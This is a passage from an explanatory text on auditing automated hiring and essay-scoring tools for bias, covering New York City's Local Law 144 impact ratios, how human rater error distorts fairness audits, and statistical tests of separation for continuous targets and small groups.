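An audit at a single cut-off can also miss a difference, because groups can pass at equal rates there and at different rates elsewhere. New York City has nevertheless based a legal requirement on one cut-off. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public.

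The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. If a tool selects people, the auditor compares the share selected from each category of sex, of race or ethnicity, and of the two combined. If it gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants. Each category's "scoring rate" is the share of its members who score above that median. The impact ratio is this rate divided by the rate of the highest-scoring category.

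The rule illustrates this with a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In the example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the impact ratio for women is 0.82. The rate is 64.2% for Hispanic applicants and 37.5% for white applicants, so the impact ratio for white applicants is 0.58.

This is a test of demographic parity at one cut-off, so it takes no account of how well anyone would do the job. The law sets no minimum for the impact ratio, but people often judge it by the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines on employee selection. Under that rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". The women's ratio of 0.82 would pass the four-fifths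 rule, but the white applicants' ratio of 0.58 would not.

### What the median can hide

Few employers interview everyone in the top half. Suppose two equally large groups of applicants have normally distributed scores with an average of 50, but the standard deviation is 12 in group a and 8 in group b. The median is 50 in both groups, so the audit reports an impact ratio of exactly 1. The results at other cut-offs are very different:

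| The employer interviews | Selected from group a | Selected from group b | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top half | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| The top quarter | 29.3% | 20.7% | 0.71 |
| The top tenth | 14.4% | 5.6% | 0.39 |
| The top hundredth | 1.91% | 0.09% | 0.05 |

An employer who interviews the top tenth takes more than twice as many people from group a as from group b. But if the employer rejects only the bottom tenth, 94.4% of group b goes forward, compared with 85.6% of group a.

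The median can mislead even when both groups' scores have the same spread. Suppose their averages are 0.28 standard deviations apart. Then 55.6% of one group and 44.4% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.80, which just meets the four-fifths rule. But 12.4% and 7.6% score in the top tenth, a ratio of 0.61. The ratio falls as the employer becomes more selective, even though the difference in averages stays the same.

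Coarse scores cause another difficulty, because the rule counts only people strictly above the median. If a tool gives marks from 1 to 5 and the median is 3, everyone with a 3 counts as a low scorer. The audit then compares the share of each group with a 4 or 5, even if the employer interviews everyone with a 3 or more.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, up to early November 2024. They call the median cut-off "unrealistic" because employers choose their own thresholds, and they recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores. Some audits already reported results for the same tool at several thresholds, and in some of these the groups' selection rates changed with the threshold.

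The data behind the audits make it even harder to judge a particular employer's decisions. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers and different kinds of job, and an employer that has never used a tool may rely entirely on other employers' data. The pooled median may therefore be far from the score at which any one employer stops reading applications. Where there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which applicants' scores came from a random number function, so the scores carried no information about how the tool treats people.

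Even so, 53% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Some of these came from tools that select people rather than score them, and a low ratio does not by itself show that an employer broke the law. Still, the median test does detect some differences, but a good result gives little reassurance about a more selective cut-off.

### Enforcement

In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. In December that year, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement and judged it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the problems included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agency agreed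 to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. DCI itself conducts audits under the law, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement.

By November 2026 the agency had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, as well as more staff and a data analysis division. In a client alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale predicts more aggressive enforcement across the agency's work and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. More enforcement could lead to more audits, but under the 2023 rule a scoring tool could still pass year after year without anyone examining the cut-off that employers actually apply.

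Federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. Under this liability, an employer can be responsible for a practice that disadvantages a group even without intent to discriminate. The four-fifths rule is a rough screen for such cases. The order did not repeal the federal statute that allows these claims, so workers can still bring them in court, and it did not change New York City's law.

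## What stands in for the truth when there are only human ratings?

Separation compares people with the same target value, but nobody can observe the mark an essay deserves. An auditor usually has one human rating per essay, or at best two. The conditional score difference (CSD) uses that rating in place of the target, and because ratings contain error, this can make a fair scorer look biased. If two people have rated some of the essays, statistical methods can correct for the error, but not for a prejudice that all the raters share.

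### Ratings, true scores and reliability

Classical test theory splits the mark H that rater j gives to essay i into two parts:

Hᵢⱼ = Tᵢ + εᵢⱼ,

where T is the true score, the average over all possible raters, and ε is the rater's error. If an essay's true score is 3.4, a rater who gives it a 3 has an error of −0.4, and one who gives it a 4 has an error of +0.6. The theory also assumes that two raters' errors on the same essay are unrelated.

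Reliability, r, is the true scores' share of the variance in ratings, Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(ε)). With one rating per essay, an auditor sees only the total variance and cannot separate the two parts. A second rating makes this possible, because both ratings contain the same true score and differ only by error. Half the average squared difference between them estimates Var(ε). If all raters' errors have the same variance, the correlation between two ratings equals the reliability.

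Human ratings of essays are often far from reliable. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) examined two public datasets that researchers use to compare scoring systems. From its figures, the average reliability of a single rating works out at about 0.76 in ASAP, a set of English essays on eight topics, and about 0.50 in ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners. About half the variance in a single rater's marks in ELLIPSE is therefore error. Even a machine that reported every true score exactly would reach a quadratic weighted kappa of only about 0.82 against the average of two ratings in that dataset.

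### How a noisy rating creates a false gap

Suppose group a has an average true score of 3.75 and group b one of 3.25, and that ratings have a reliability of 0.66 within each group. A machine reports each essay's true score exactly, so it satisfies separation perfectly. An auditor who cannot see the true scores compares essays with the same human rating instead. If true scores and errors are normally distributed, Kelley's formula, with each group's own mean, gives the average machine score at each rating:

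| Human rating | Average machine score, group a | Average machine score, group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.60 | 2.43 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 3.09 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 3.92 | 3.75 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 4.41 | 0.17 |

The machine seems to favour group a by 0.17 marks at every rating. This gap is (1 − r) times the difference between the group averages, or 0.34 × 0.5. It comes from the same regression to the mean that made equal test scores mean different things in different groups. Among essays rated 4, one from group b is more likely to have had a generous rater than one from group a. The machine's score doesn't depend on the rater's generosity, so it tends to be lower for the essay from group b.

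Collecting more essays leaves the false gap at 0.17 marks and only makes it more statistically significant. Matching essays by human rating doesn't help either, because the matched essays still differ in their true scores. Averaging more ratings per essay does reduce the gap, but slowly, to 0.10 marks with two ratings and 0.06 with four.

The error always favours the group with the higher average, so it can also hide real bias. If the machine took 0.17 marks off every essay in group a, the auditor would find no gap.

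The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much rater error mattered in Loukina and colleagues' test of a real speech-scoring engine. The engine gave German speakers 0.49 marks more than Japanese speakers with equal human ratings. A machine that reported true scores would have shown a gap of roughly 0.36 (0.34 times the 1.06 marks between the two groups' average ratings). The engine pulled its marks towards the middle, which would make the false gap smaller, but reliability within one language group is lower than across all six, which would make it larger. Rater error could still explain much of the 0.49.

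Economists face the same problem when they compare teachers' judgements with test scores. Dutch teachers recommend a secondary school track for each student at about age 12. *Teacher bias or measurement error?* (van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen, 2024) used records of 148,019 students and found that those from richer families got higher recommendations than poorer students with the same test score. A one-standard-deviation increase in parents' income went with a 2.8-percentage-point rise in the share recommended for at least the college track. Noise in the test scores explained 35% to 43% of this gap, depending on the correction method. The rest could be bias, or could reflect things teachers are supposed to consider, such as motivation.

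Van Huizen and colleagues also proved that shrinking the noisy scores towards the overall average beforehand leaves the false gap unchanged. Shrinking changes people's scores but not who shares a score with whom, so the auditor still compares the same people.

### Two ways to correct for rater error

Johnson and McCaffrey propose two tests of separation that allow for rater error. The simpler one is errors-in-variables regression. If true scores were visible, an auditor could fit

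S = β₀ + β₁T + βₐ + noise,

where βₐ is the average advantage of group a over a reference group at the same true score. Under separation, every βₐ is zero.

Least squares, the usual way to fit such a line, works from sums of products of the variables. Suppose the auditor puts human ratings in place of true scores. Rater errors are unrelated to group and to machine score, so they average out of nearly every sum. They don't average out of the sum of squared ratings, which is too large by about n × Var(ε) for n essays. The correction subtracts that amount:

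β̂ = (D′D − nV)⁻¹ D′S.

Here D is a table with one row per essay. Each row contains a 1, the human rating minus the average rating, and a 1 or 0 for each group except the reference group. The matrix V is zero except in the entry for squared ratings, which is Var(ε). To estimate Var(ε), the auditor needs two ratings for some of the essays.

For two groups, van Huizen and colleagues give a formula that shows the effect of the correction:

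corrected gap = measured gap − slope × difference in average ratings × (1 − r)/r,

where the slope is that of the machine score on the human rating. In the example above, the measured gap is 0.17 and the slope is 0.66, so the corrected gap is 0.17 − 0.66 × 0.5 × 0.34/0.66 = 0. The result depends on getting the reliability right. An auditor who believed it was 0.75 would subtract only 0.11 and still report a gap of 0.06.

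The other method is a structural equation model, a set of equations for observed and unobserved quantities that the auditor fits together:

- H = T + ε for each human rating;
- S = cₐ + bₐT + noise with variance vₐ;
- T = μₐ + individual variation.

The model lets groups differ in their average true score and in how much true scores vary. Separation requires the intercept c, the slope b and the noise variance v to be the same in every group. The auditor fits the model once with these three free to differ between groups and once with them constrained to be equal, then checks whether the first version fits significantly better.

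Errors-in-variables regression uses a single slope for everyone and compares only averages, so, like CSD, it can miss a gap that varies along the scale or a machine that is less dependable for one group. The structural equation model can detect the first through the slopes and the second through the noise variances. If the noise is normal and the lines are straight, c, b and v determine the whole distribution of machine scores at each true score, so equality of all three across groups amounts to full separation. But the test can mislead if those assumptions are wrong.

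### A test on three reading questions

Johnson and McCaffrey tried both methods on middle school students' written answers to three questions about a passage on an animal's habitat and behaviour. Students had to give one piece of evidence for a claim in the first question and two in the second. In the third, they had to compare two positions and argue whether one was more persuasive. A randomly assigned rater marked each answer, and a second rater marked about 5% of them.

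The scoring model was a deliberately simple regression whose inputs recorded which pairs of adjacent characters, such as "tw" or "mo", appeared in the answer. Each answer got its score from a version of the model that had not been trained on it.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | about 18,500 | about 18,500 | about 16,200 |
| Scale | 3 points | 3 points | 4 points |
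| Correlation between two human raters | 0.911 | 0.907 | 0.876 |
| Correlation between machine and human | 0.841 | 0.787 | 0.738 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa, machine and human | 0.829 | 0.765 | 0.707 |
| Share of true-score variance the machine explained | 78% | 68% | 62% |
| Errors-in-variables test statistic | 17.46 | 9.88 | 212.49 |
| Structural equation test statistic | 84.52 | 139.83 | 396.40 |

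With seven racial and ethnic groups, the 5% significance threshold is about 12.6 for the errors-in-variables test and about 28.9 for the structural equation test. All six results are significant except the one from the errors-in-variables test on question 2.

Johnson and McCaffrey suggest that errors-in-variables regression may be less able to detect violations. It also tests for fewer kinds of violation, so question 2 might have unequal slopes or noise but similar averages. A third possibility is that the structural equation test was too sensitive, because it assumes normal distributions, and marks on a three-point scale cannot be normally distributed.

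The regression also estimates how many marks each group gains or loses, compared with the average student, when true scores are equal:

| Group | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | −0.006 | −0.022 | −0.116 |
| Asian | +0.041 | +0.035 | +0.108 |
| Black | −0.007 | −0.001 | −0.084 |
| Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | −0.018 | −0.009 | −0.095 |
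| Hispanic | −0.002 | +0.005 | −0.060 |
| White | −0.001 | −0.003 | +0.038 |
| Multiracial | +0.012 | −0.007 | +0.066 |

Question 1 failed both tests, yet the largest gap between any two groups was 0.06 marks. With 18,500 answers, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Question 3 had a much larger gap, 0.22 marks on a four-point scale, between Asian and American Indian or Alaska Native students. Johnson and McCaffrey set no general limit for such effects and think it should depend on the stakes of the test and whether a human also marks the answer, among other things.

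Johnson and McCaffrey then looked for the character pairs behind the gap on question 3. Of the five that most favoured Asian students, four came from words in the question, such as "two" and "persuasive". Asian students repeated the question's wording more often. They also used more distinct pairs (127 on average, against 82 for American Indian or Alaska Native students), which alone gave them about 0.07 marks. Statistics can't settle whether a machine should reward these habits, so Johnson and McCaffrey leave that to subject experts. They also tried refitting the model to shrink the gaps.

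### A prejudice that all raters share

Both methods assume that human ratings are fair, meaning that essays with the same true score get the same ratings on average in every group. If raters are assigned at random, this always holds, because the true score is defined as the average rating that raters would give. The assumption therefore holds even if raters are prejudiced against a group.

Suppose every rater takes a quarter of a mark off essays from group b, perhaps because of a dialect feature that the rubric says to ignore. The true scores of those essays are then a quarter of a mark lower. A machine trained on the ratings will learn to make the same deduction and can satisfy separation exactly. A machine that ignored the dialect would violate separation, because it would give group b a quarter of a mark more than group a at the same true score.

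A prejudice that only some raters hold makes raters disagree more. If a quarter of the raters take a whole mark off group b's essays and the rest take off nothing, group b's true scores again fall by a quarter of a mark, but the error variance of its ratings also rises by 0.19. An auditor with enough double-marked essays could detect this by estimating the error variance separately for each group. Johnson and McCaffrey's methods assume that the error variance is equal across groups.

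Uto notes a related problem for measures of accuracy. Averaging several ratings removes errors that raters make independently, but not errors they make in the same direction.

Testing companies check their raters, often by mixing in answers that several experts have already marked, without telling the raters which ones they are. This can identify a rater whose marks differ from the experts', but it can't detect a prejudice that the experts share.

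The same difficulty arises with other targets. Risk scores for defendants usually predict arrest, although the courts care about offending, and police may arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, proposed a sensitivity analysis, which tests how conclusions about a score's fairness change under different assumptions about bias in the recorded outcome. In two criminal justice datasets, even small biases could cast doubt on the original conclusion. An auditor of essay scores could likewise report how large a shared prejudice would have to be to cancel or reverse the gap. For the widest gap on question 3, it would have to be 0.22 marks.

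### Differential item functioning

Test developers have a similar problem with individual questions, which they call items. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, write this as

P(Y = 1 | Θ = θ, A = a) ≠ P(Y = 1 | Θ = θ, A = b),

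where Y = 1 is a correct answer and Θ is ability. An item without DIF therefore satisfies separation, with the answer as the score and ability as the target.

A 2019 New York algebra question about bicycles and tricycles required students to know how many wheels each has, so someone who was good at algebra but still learning English could get it wrong. A difference in raw success rates is not enough to show differential item functioning (DIF), since the groups may differ in ability. For example, about 27% more boys than girls correctly answered a basketball question on the SAT in the 1980s. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the gap was due to the basketball setting and how much to a difference in mathematical ability.

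Ability is unobserved, like an essay's true score, so test developers estimate it from the other items. The common Mantel–Haenszel method sorts people by total score and compares the groups' odds of a correct answer at each score level. The method needs anchor items, which are known or assumed to be free of differential item functioning. If every item disadvantages group b equally, group b's total scores fall and no single item stands out. Culpepper and colleagues' analysis of the SAT relied on a similar assumption.

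*Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) suggests running a DIF analysis on the human scores for essays first, and then on the machine scores. If the test also has multiple-choice questions, for instance, they can be used to estimate ability. If group b's essays get lower human marks than group a's among students who do equally well on the other questions, the raters may be prejudiced, the essay topic may suit group a better, or the essay may measure a skill that the other questions miss. If the machine scores show a larger difference than the human ones, the extra difference probably comes from the machine scoring.

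### Are human markers biased?

Experiments give the clearest evidence, because researchers can show the same work to different markers and change only what the markers are told about the student. The difference in marks then measures bias without anyone needing to know the true score. *Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) combined 20 such studies with 1,935 markers and found an average effect of 0.36 standard deviations. The studies covered not only protected groups but also information about students' looks, earlier poor work and educational difficulties.

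In Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, David Quinn describes an experiment in which 1,549 American teachers each read a short piece of writing by a second-grade boy about his weekend. The two versions differed only in the name of the boy's brother, Dashawn or Connor, chosen to suggest a Black or a white author. About 35% of teachers rated the "Connor" version at or above grade level, compared with 30% for the "Dashawn" version, a gap of 4.7 percentage points before rounding.

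The same teachers marked the piece again with a rubric that described four levels of storytelling, and the gap disappeared. A specific rubric might therefore reduce the prejudice that enters the target. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the bias, because every teacher used the rubric second and its scale had four points instead of seven. The teachers also marked only one piece of writing.

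In exploratory results, white teachers were about 8 percentage points less likely to rate the essay at grade level when the brother in it was called "Dashawn", while teachers of colour showed no such gap. If that pattern is real, recruiting different raters would change the true score. Exam markers often do not see students' names, but an essay can still mention a brother's name.

### Comparing ratings with an outside test

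Another approach compares teachers' judgements with anonymous tests, which brings back the problem of noisy measurement. Zhu (2024), in *New Findings on Racial Bias in Teachers' Evaluations of Student Achievement*, used North Carolina records for grades 3 to 8. At equal test scores, teachers rated Black students lower than white students, as earlier studies had found. To correct for noise, Zhu used a second test result for each student, such as the previous year's score, since luck on one test should not carry over to the other. After this correction the gap reversed, and teachers were 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points more likely to rate Black students than white students as proficient in mathematics, and 0.6 to 3.2 points more likely in reading.

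Evidence from the same state can therefore appear to conflict. According to Duke University, Rangel and Shi found that relatively new teachers were about 2.5 points less likely to rate Black students as proficient than white students with the same test results. This matches the direction of Zhu's uncorrected estimates but not that of the corrected ones.

*Discrimination in Grading?* (Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme, 2026) compared teachers' grades with anonymous test scores for students in Germany, about 93,000 in German and 81,000 in mathematics. Students who were born abroad or had a parent born abroad did worse than others on both measures, but the gap was smaller in teachers' grades, by 0.26 standard deviations in German and 0.20 in mathematics. About half of this difference arose because these students were more often in classes or schools with lenient grading.

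Bredtmann and colleagues conclude that teachers favour minority students. However, if grades reflect the tested skills less closely than the test does, the gap in grades, measured in standard deviations, will be narrower than the gap in test scores even when teachers treat everyone alike. The same problem affects the difference of standardised means.

An outside test can itself be biased. Zhu could not tell whether teachers were generous to Black students or the state test understated what those students knew. Later course grades are another possible criterion, but they usually come from human markers too. And Millsap showed that even a fair measure will generally predict later grades differently for groups that differ in average ability.

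## How is a violation measured from a limited sample?

With a yes-or-no target and two groups, an auditor who checks separation compares four proportions, a true positive rate and a false positive rate for each group. A six-point essay scale needs more comparisons, but many essays share each mark, so the auditor can still compare the groups' scores at each mark. This is much harder with a continuous target. If a college records grade averages from 0 to 4 to two decimal places, there are 401 possible values, so a sample of 1,000 students has only two or three per value on average, often all from the same group. The auditor can pool similar students or fit a model instead, but both require assumptions about how scores change with the target.

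### Why no test works in general

A statistical test of separation is valid if it rarely raises a false alarm, say at most 5% of the time when separation holds, and powerful if it usually detects a real violation. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that when the target is continuous, no test can be both without further assumptions. A test that keeps false alarms to 5% for every possible distribution of the data also detects any given violation at most 5% of the time, however large the sample, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random 5% of the time.

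Data showing a violation could always have come from an almost identical situation in which separation holds. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the thirtieth decimal place of a number. Suppose students in group b get lower scores than students in group a with similar grade averages. Conceivably, everyone in group b has an even digit in the thirtieth decimal place of their exact average, everyone in group a has an odd one, and the scorer deducts points for even digits. Group membership would then not help predict the score once the exact average is known, so separation would hold. No sample could reveal this unless somebody thought to look at that digit. In their proof, Shah and Peters hide information in the target's far digits in much the same way, and their method works for any violation.

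Such a digit is implausible, and an auditor can rule it out by assuming smoothness, meaning that people with nearly equal targets have nearly the same distribution of scores and nearly the same mix of groups. The theorem does not affect tests of independence, because the auditor can shuffle group labels among everybody and check whether the real labels give an unusual result. Nor does it affect tests of separation on a six-point scale, because the auditor can shuffle labels among people with the same mark.

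He et al. doubt that the theorem explains the false alarms that are common in practice. They studied tests that predict two variables from a third and check whether the prediction errors are related, and they traced the false alarms to inaccurate predictions. Shah and Peters proposed a test of this kind. To check separation, it predicts the score and the group from the target, multiplies each person's two errors and averages the products. The average should be close to zero if separation holds. Neither prediction has to be very accurate, because only the product of their mean squared errors has to shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of people. Like the conditional score difference (CSD), the test can miss a gap that reverses along the scale.

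### Sorting people into bins

A simpler method sorts people into bins by target value and compares the groups within each bin. This assumes that differences in the target within a bin do not matter. Take the earlier model in which true scores average 3.75 in group a and 3.25 in group b, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and suppose a machine reports every true score exactly. Separation holds. But in a bin from 3 to 4, the average score is 3.52 in group a and 3.48 in group b, because group a's essays tend to lie nearer the top of the bin. The machine appears to favour group a by 0.04 marks, and wider bins make the false gap larger:

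| Bin | Width | False gap | Essays in the bin, out of 500 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 5.5 | 4 | 0.38 | 474 |
| 2.5 to 4.5 | 2 | 0.15 | 334 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 0.04 | 186 |
| 3.25 to 3.75 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 96 |

Once the bins are fairly narrow, halving their width cuts the false gap to about a quarter of its size. It also leaves fewer essays in each bin, so chance affects each comparison more. If essay quality varies continuously, whole marks are themselves bins, but a width of one mark creates only a small false gap in this example.

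To test whether the gaps could be due to chance, an auditor can shuffle the group labels within each bin many times and count how often the shuffled data show gaps as large as the real ones. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) showed that this controls the rate of false alarms if the distributions are smooth and the number of bins grows fast enough with the sample. Under the smoothness condition in the paper's simulations, the number of bins must at least double when the sample becomes 16 times as large.

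The bins can be as small as two people. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in a paper also called *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, sort people by target and pair each with a neighbour. In the pairs with one member from each group, the auditor notes who has the higher score. If separation holds and the two targets are practically equal, either member is equally likely to have the higher score. One pair gives little evidence, but the evidence accumulates over hundreds of pairs. Chen and colleagues proved that for smooth distributions, using pairs loses only a limited amount of power compared with the best possible test.

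### Guessing the group from the score

If separation holds, a score doesn't help predict someone's group once the target is known. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, turned this into a measure by training two classifiers to predict group membership, one from the target alone and the other from the target and the score.

Suppose the target alone gives a student a 50% chance of belonging to group a, and adding the score raises this to 67%. The odds have risen from 1 to 2. Among students with this target, the student's score is therefore twice as common in group a as in group b. This number is called a density ratio, and the measure is its average over all n people:

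r = (1/n) Σ [ρ(a | yᵢ, sᵢ) / (1 − ρ(a | yᵢ, sᵢ))] × [(1 − ρ(a | yᵢ)) / ρ(a | yᵢ)],

where ρ(a | …) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the person belongs to group a. Under separation r is 1. With perfect classifiers it can never fall below 1, so it does not show which group the scorer favours.

A single person can dominate the average. Suppose a student's estimated chance of being in group a is 50% given the target alone, and 99.9% given both the target and the score. The student's ratio is then 999. In a sample of 1,000, that student alone adds about 1 to the average and makes a fair scorer look badly unfair.

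Steinberg and colleagues therefore also used conditional mutual information, which takes logarithms:

I = (1/n) Σ log [ρ(gᵢ | yᵢ, sᵢ) / ρ(gᵢ | yᵢ)],

where gᵢ is the person's actual group. They divide this by the entropy of group membership given the target, a measure of how uncertain the group still is once the target is known. The result is 0 if the score reveals nothing more about the group, and 1 if target and score together reveal it completely. If the score changed the probabilities from 50–50 to 80–20 for everyone, the result would be 0.28. This measure also works for more than two groups.

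They tried both measures on 1,000 simulated people, about 70% of them in one group:

| Simulated scorer | Average density ratio | Conditional mutual information, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Same errors in both groups | 1.02 | −0.01 |
| Average score shifted between groups | 9.71 | 0.89 |
| Errors more spread out in one group | 1.73 | 0.32 |

The true value of the information measure cannot be negative, so the −0.01 is an estimation error. Both measures detected the difference in spread, which a comparison of average scores would have missed.

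Like R², however, neither measure is expressed in marks. The information measure is 1, its maximum, for the earlier scorer that was exact for group a and 0.1 marks too low for everyone in group b. It would also be 1 if the scorer instead deducted three marks from everyone in group b.

### Age, income and other continuous characteristics

These classifiers need groups, but characteristics such as age and income are continuous. Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, extended the information measure by replacing the classifiers with two linear regressions. To check separation by age, one regression predicts age from the target, and the other predicts it from target and score. (One formula in the paper has the score in place of the target in the smaller regression, but that would measure sufficiency.) Xi and Yu assume that people's ages are normally distributed around the predictions, with the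 same spread everywhere. If both regressions are fitted and evaluated on the same data, the measure simplifies to

C = ln(σ₁ / σ₂),

where σ₁ is the typical error when predicting age from the target alone and σ₂ the typical error with the score added. If the score reduces the error from 15 years to 14, C is ln(15/14), or 0.07.

For a model that predicted crime rates in 1,994 American communities, C was 0.20 for the share of Black residents, 0.27 for the share of white residents and 0.002 for the share of Asian residents. Xi and Yu also checked C on characteristics with two groups, where it rose and fell with Steinberg and colleagues' measures. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it does not show that linear regression suits continuous characteristics. For example, if a scorer marks down the youngest and the oldest people equally, a linear regression may find no link with age.

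All these measures depend on auxiliary models, which add their own errors. Xi and Yu acknowledge, as Steinberg and colleagues had, that it can be hard to tell a fair score from a poor auxiliary model. A classifier that fails to use the information in the score makes an unfair score look fair. Conversely, if the model that uses only the target misses a pattern that the score helps the other model find, the difference between the models looks like a violation. Auditors should at least evaluate the models on data they were not trained on, and check whether different kinds of model produce similar results.

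Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, used a measure that is not limited to straight lines. An ordinary correlation can be zero even when one variable determines the other. *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (2019) gives the example of a number spread evenly between −1 and 1 and its square. Maximal correlation, also called the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi coefficient, transforms both variables in whatever way makes them correlate most strongly:

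HGR(U, V) = the highest possible correlation between f(U) and g(V), over all functions f and g.

*Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) states that the maximal correlation is zero only if the variables are independent, and 1 if they are strictly dependent. In the earlier example, where group a had marks of 3, 3, 3, 3 and group b had 1, 1, 5, 5, the ordinary correlation between mark and group is zero. The maximal correlation is 1, because knowing whether a mark is a 3 reveals the group. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022) notes that when two variables are jointly normal, transforming them does not strengthen their correlation, so the maximal correlation equals the absolute value of the ordinary one.

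For independence, an auditor calculates the maximal correlation between score and characteristic over everybody. For separation, the auditor calculates it among people with the same target value, which again requires bins or smoothing. The maximal correlation allows any function, so if no two people in the sample have the same score, some function converts each score into its owner's exact age, and the correlation is always 1. A useful estimate therefore has to restrict the functions or smooth the data. Mary and colleagues estimated an upper bound on the coefficient from smoothed distributions, so their results depend on the amount of smoothing.

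### The resampling test

The measures so far estimate the size of a violation. Romano, Bates and Candès, in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* (2020), instead proposed a test of whether chance could explain the data. It works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. On one part, train a model to predict people's scores from their group and target.
3. On the other part, measure the model's mean squared error.
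4. Give each person in that part a random dummy group, drawn from the mix of groups at their target value. If 40% of students with a grade average of 3.0 belong to group b, each of them gets the label b with a probability of 40%.
5. Measure the model's error again with the dummy groups in place of the real ones. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times, drawing new dummies each time.
6. Calculate the p-value, (1 + the number of dummy errors at or below the real error) / (1 + the number of repetitions).

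The draw in step 4 ignores people's scores, so the dummy data always satisfy separation. If the real data satisfy it too, the real groups are like another set of dummies, and the real error is unlikely to be unusually low. If separation fails, the real groups help to predict the scores, and few sets of dummies give an error as low. If four of 999 repetitions give an error at or below the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005.

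Romano and colleagues tried the test on simulated data in which 90% of people belonged to one group. An ordinary regression had a typical error of 1.79 for the majority and 5.48 for the minority, and the test gave a p-value of 0.001.

The test assumes that the auditor knows the mix of groups at each target value. On an essay scale, the auditor can shuffle the group labels within each mark instead of estimating this mix. With a continuous target, the auditor has to estimate it by smoothing, and a poor estimate can cause false alarms. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) reports that one-off tests can sometimes tolerate small estimation errors, but tests that run continuously as data arrive tolerate them less well. He and Sutherland developed a continuous test that is more robust to these errors and tried it on fairness tasks.

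A high p-value doesn't show that a scorer is fair. The test can miss violations, and *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* states that for continuous scores there is no known way to certify separation or put an exact limit on how badly a model violates it. The test also assumes that people's data are independent, which may be wrong if classes of students learned to write from the same teacher. A p-value depends on the sample size as well as the violation, so comparing p-values from audits of different sizes doesn't show which scorer is fairer.

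### Small groups

Suppose an auditor looks at essays with a human rating of 3, of which 500 come from group a and 50 from group b. Machine scores for these essays have a standard deviation of 0.6 in each group, and group b's average is 0.15 marks lower. The standard error of this gap is

0.6 × √(1/500 + 1/50) = 0.089,

and the 95% confidence interval is 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.089, or from −0.02 to 0.32 marks. The data are therefore compatible with no gap at all and with a gap of almost a third of a mark. Collecting more essays from group a would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would only reduce the margin from 0.174 to 1.96 × 0.6 × √(1/50), or 0.166. The interval also covers only sampling error, and leaves out the false gap that noisy human ratings create.

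If the 50 essays were spread over several ratings, the gap at each rating would be even less certain. The auditor could pool the essays across ratings, as CSD does, by assuming the same gap at every rating.

Some measures are also biased upwards in small samples. The largest gap in pass rates over all cut-offs cannot be negative, so chance differences never cancel out. With continuous scores for 500 essays from one group and 50 from the other, this gap averages about 12 percentage points even if the two groups have identical distributions. An auditor should compare the measured gap with the gaps found after randomly shuffling the group labels, rather than with zero.

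Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. If a scorer treats seven groups fairly and an auditor runs an independent test for each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30%.

Empirical Bayes methods address both small samples and multiple groups by using the results for all groups to interpret each group's result. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) combines these methods with loss functions, which specify how bad each kind of wrong decision is. It reports that the resulting test is more robust to small samples than traditional tests.

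A simple calculation shows how the two ideas can work together. Suppose the results for many groups suggest that true gaps are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 marks. A measured gap of 0.15 is then probably partly luck, just as a very high essay mark is. The estimate keeps a share of it equal to

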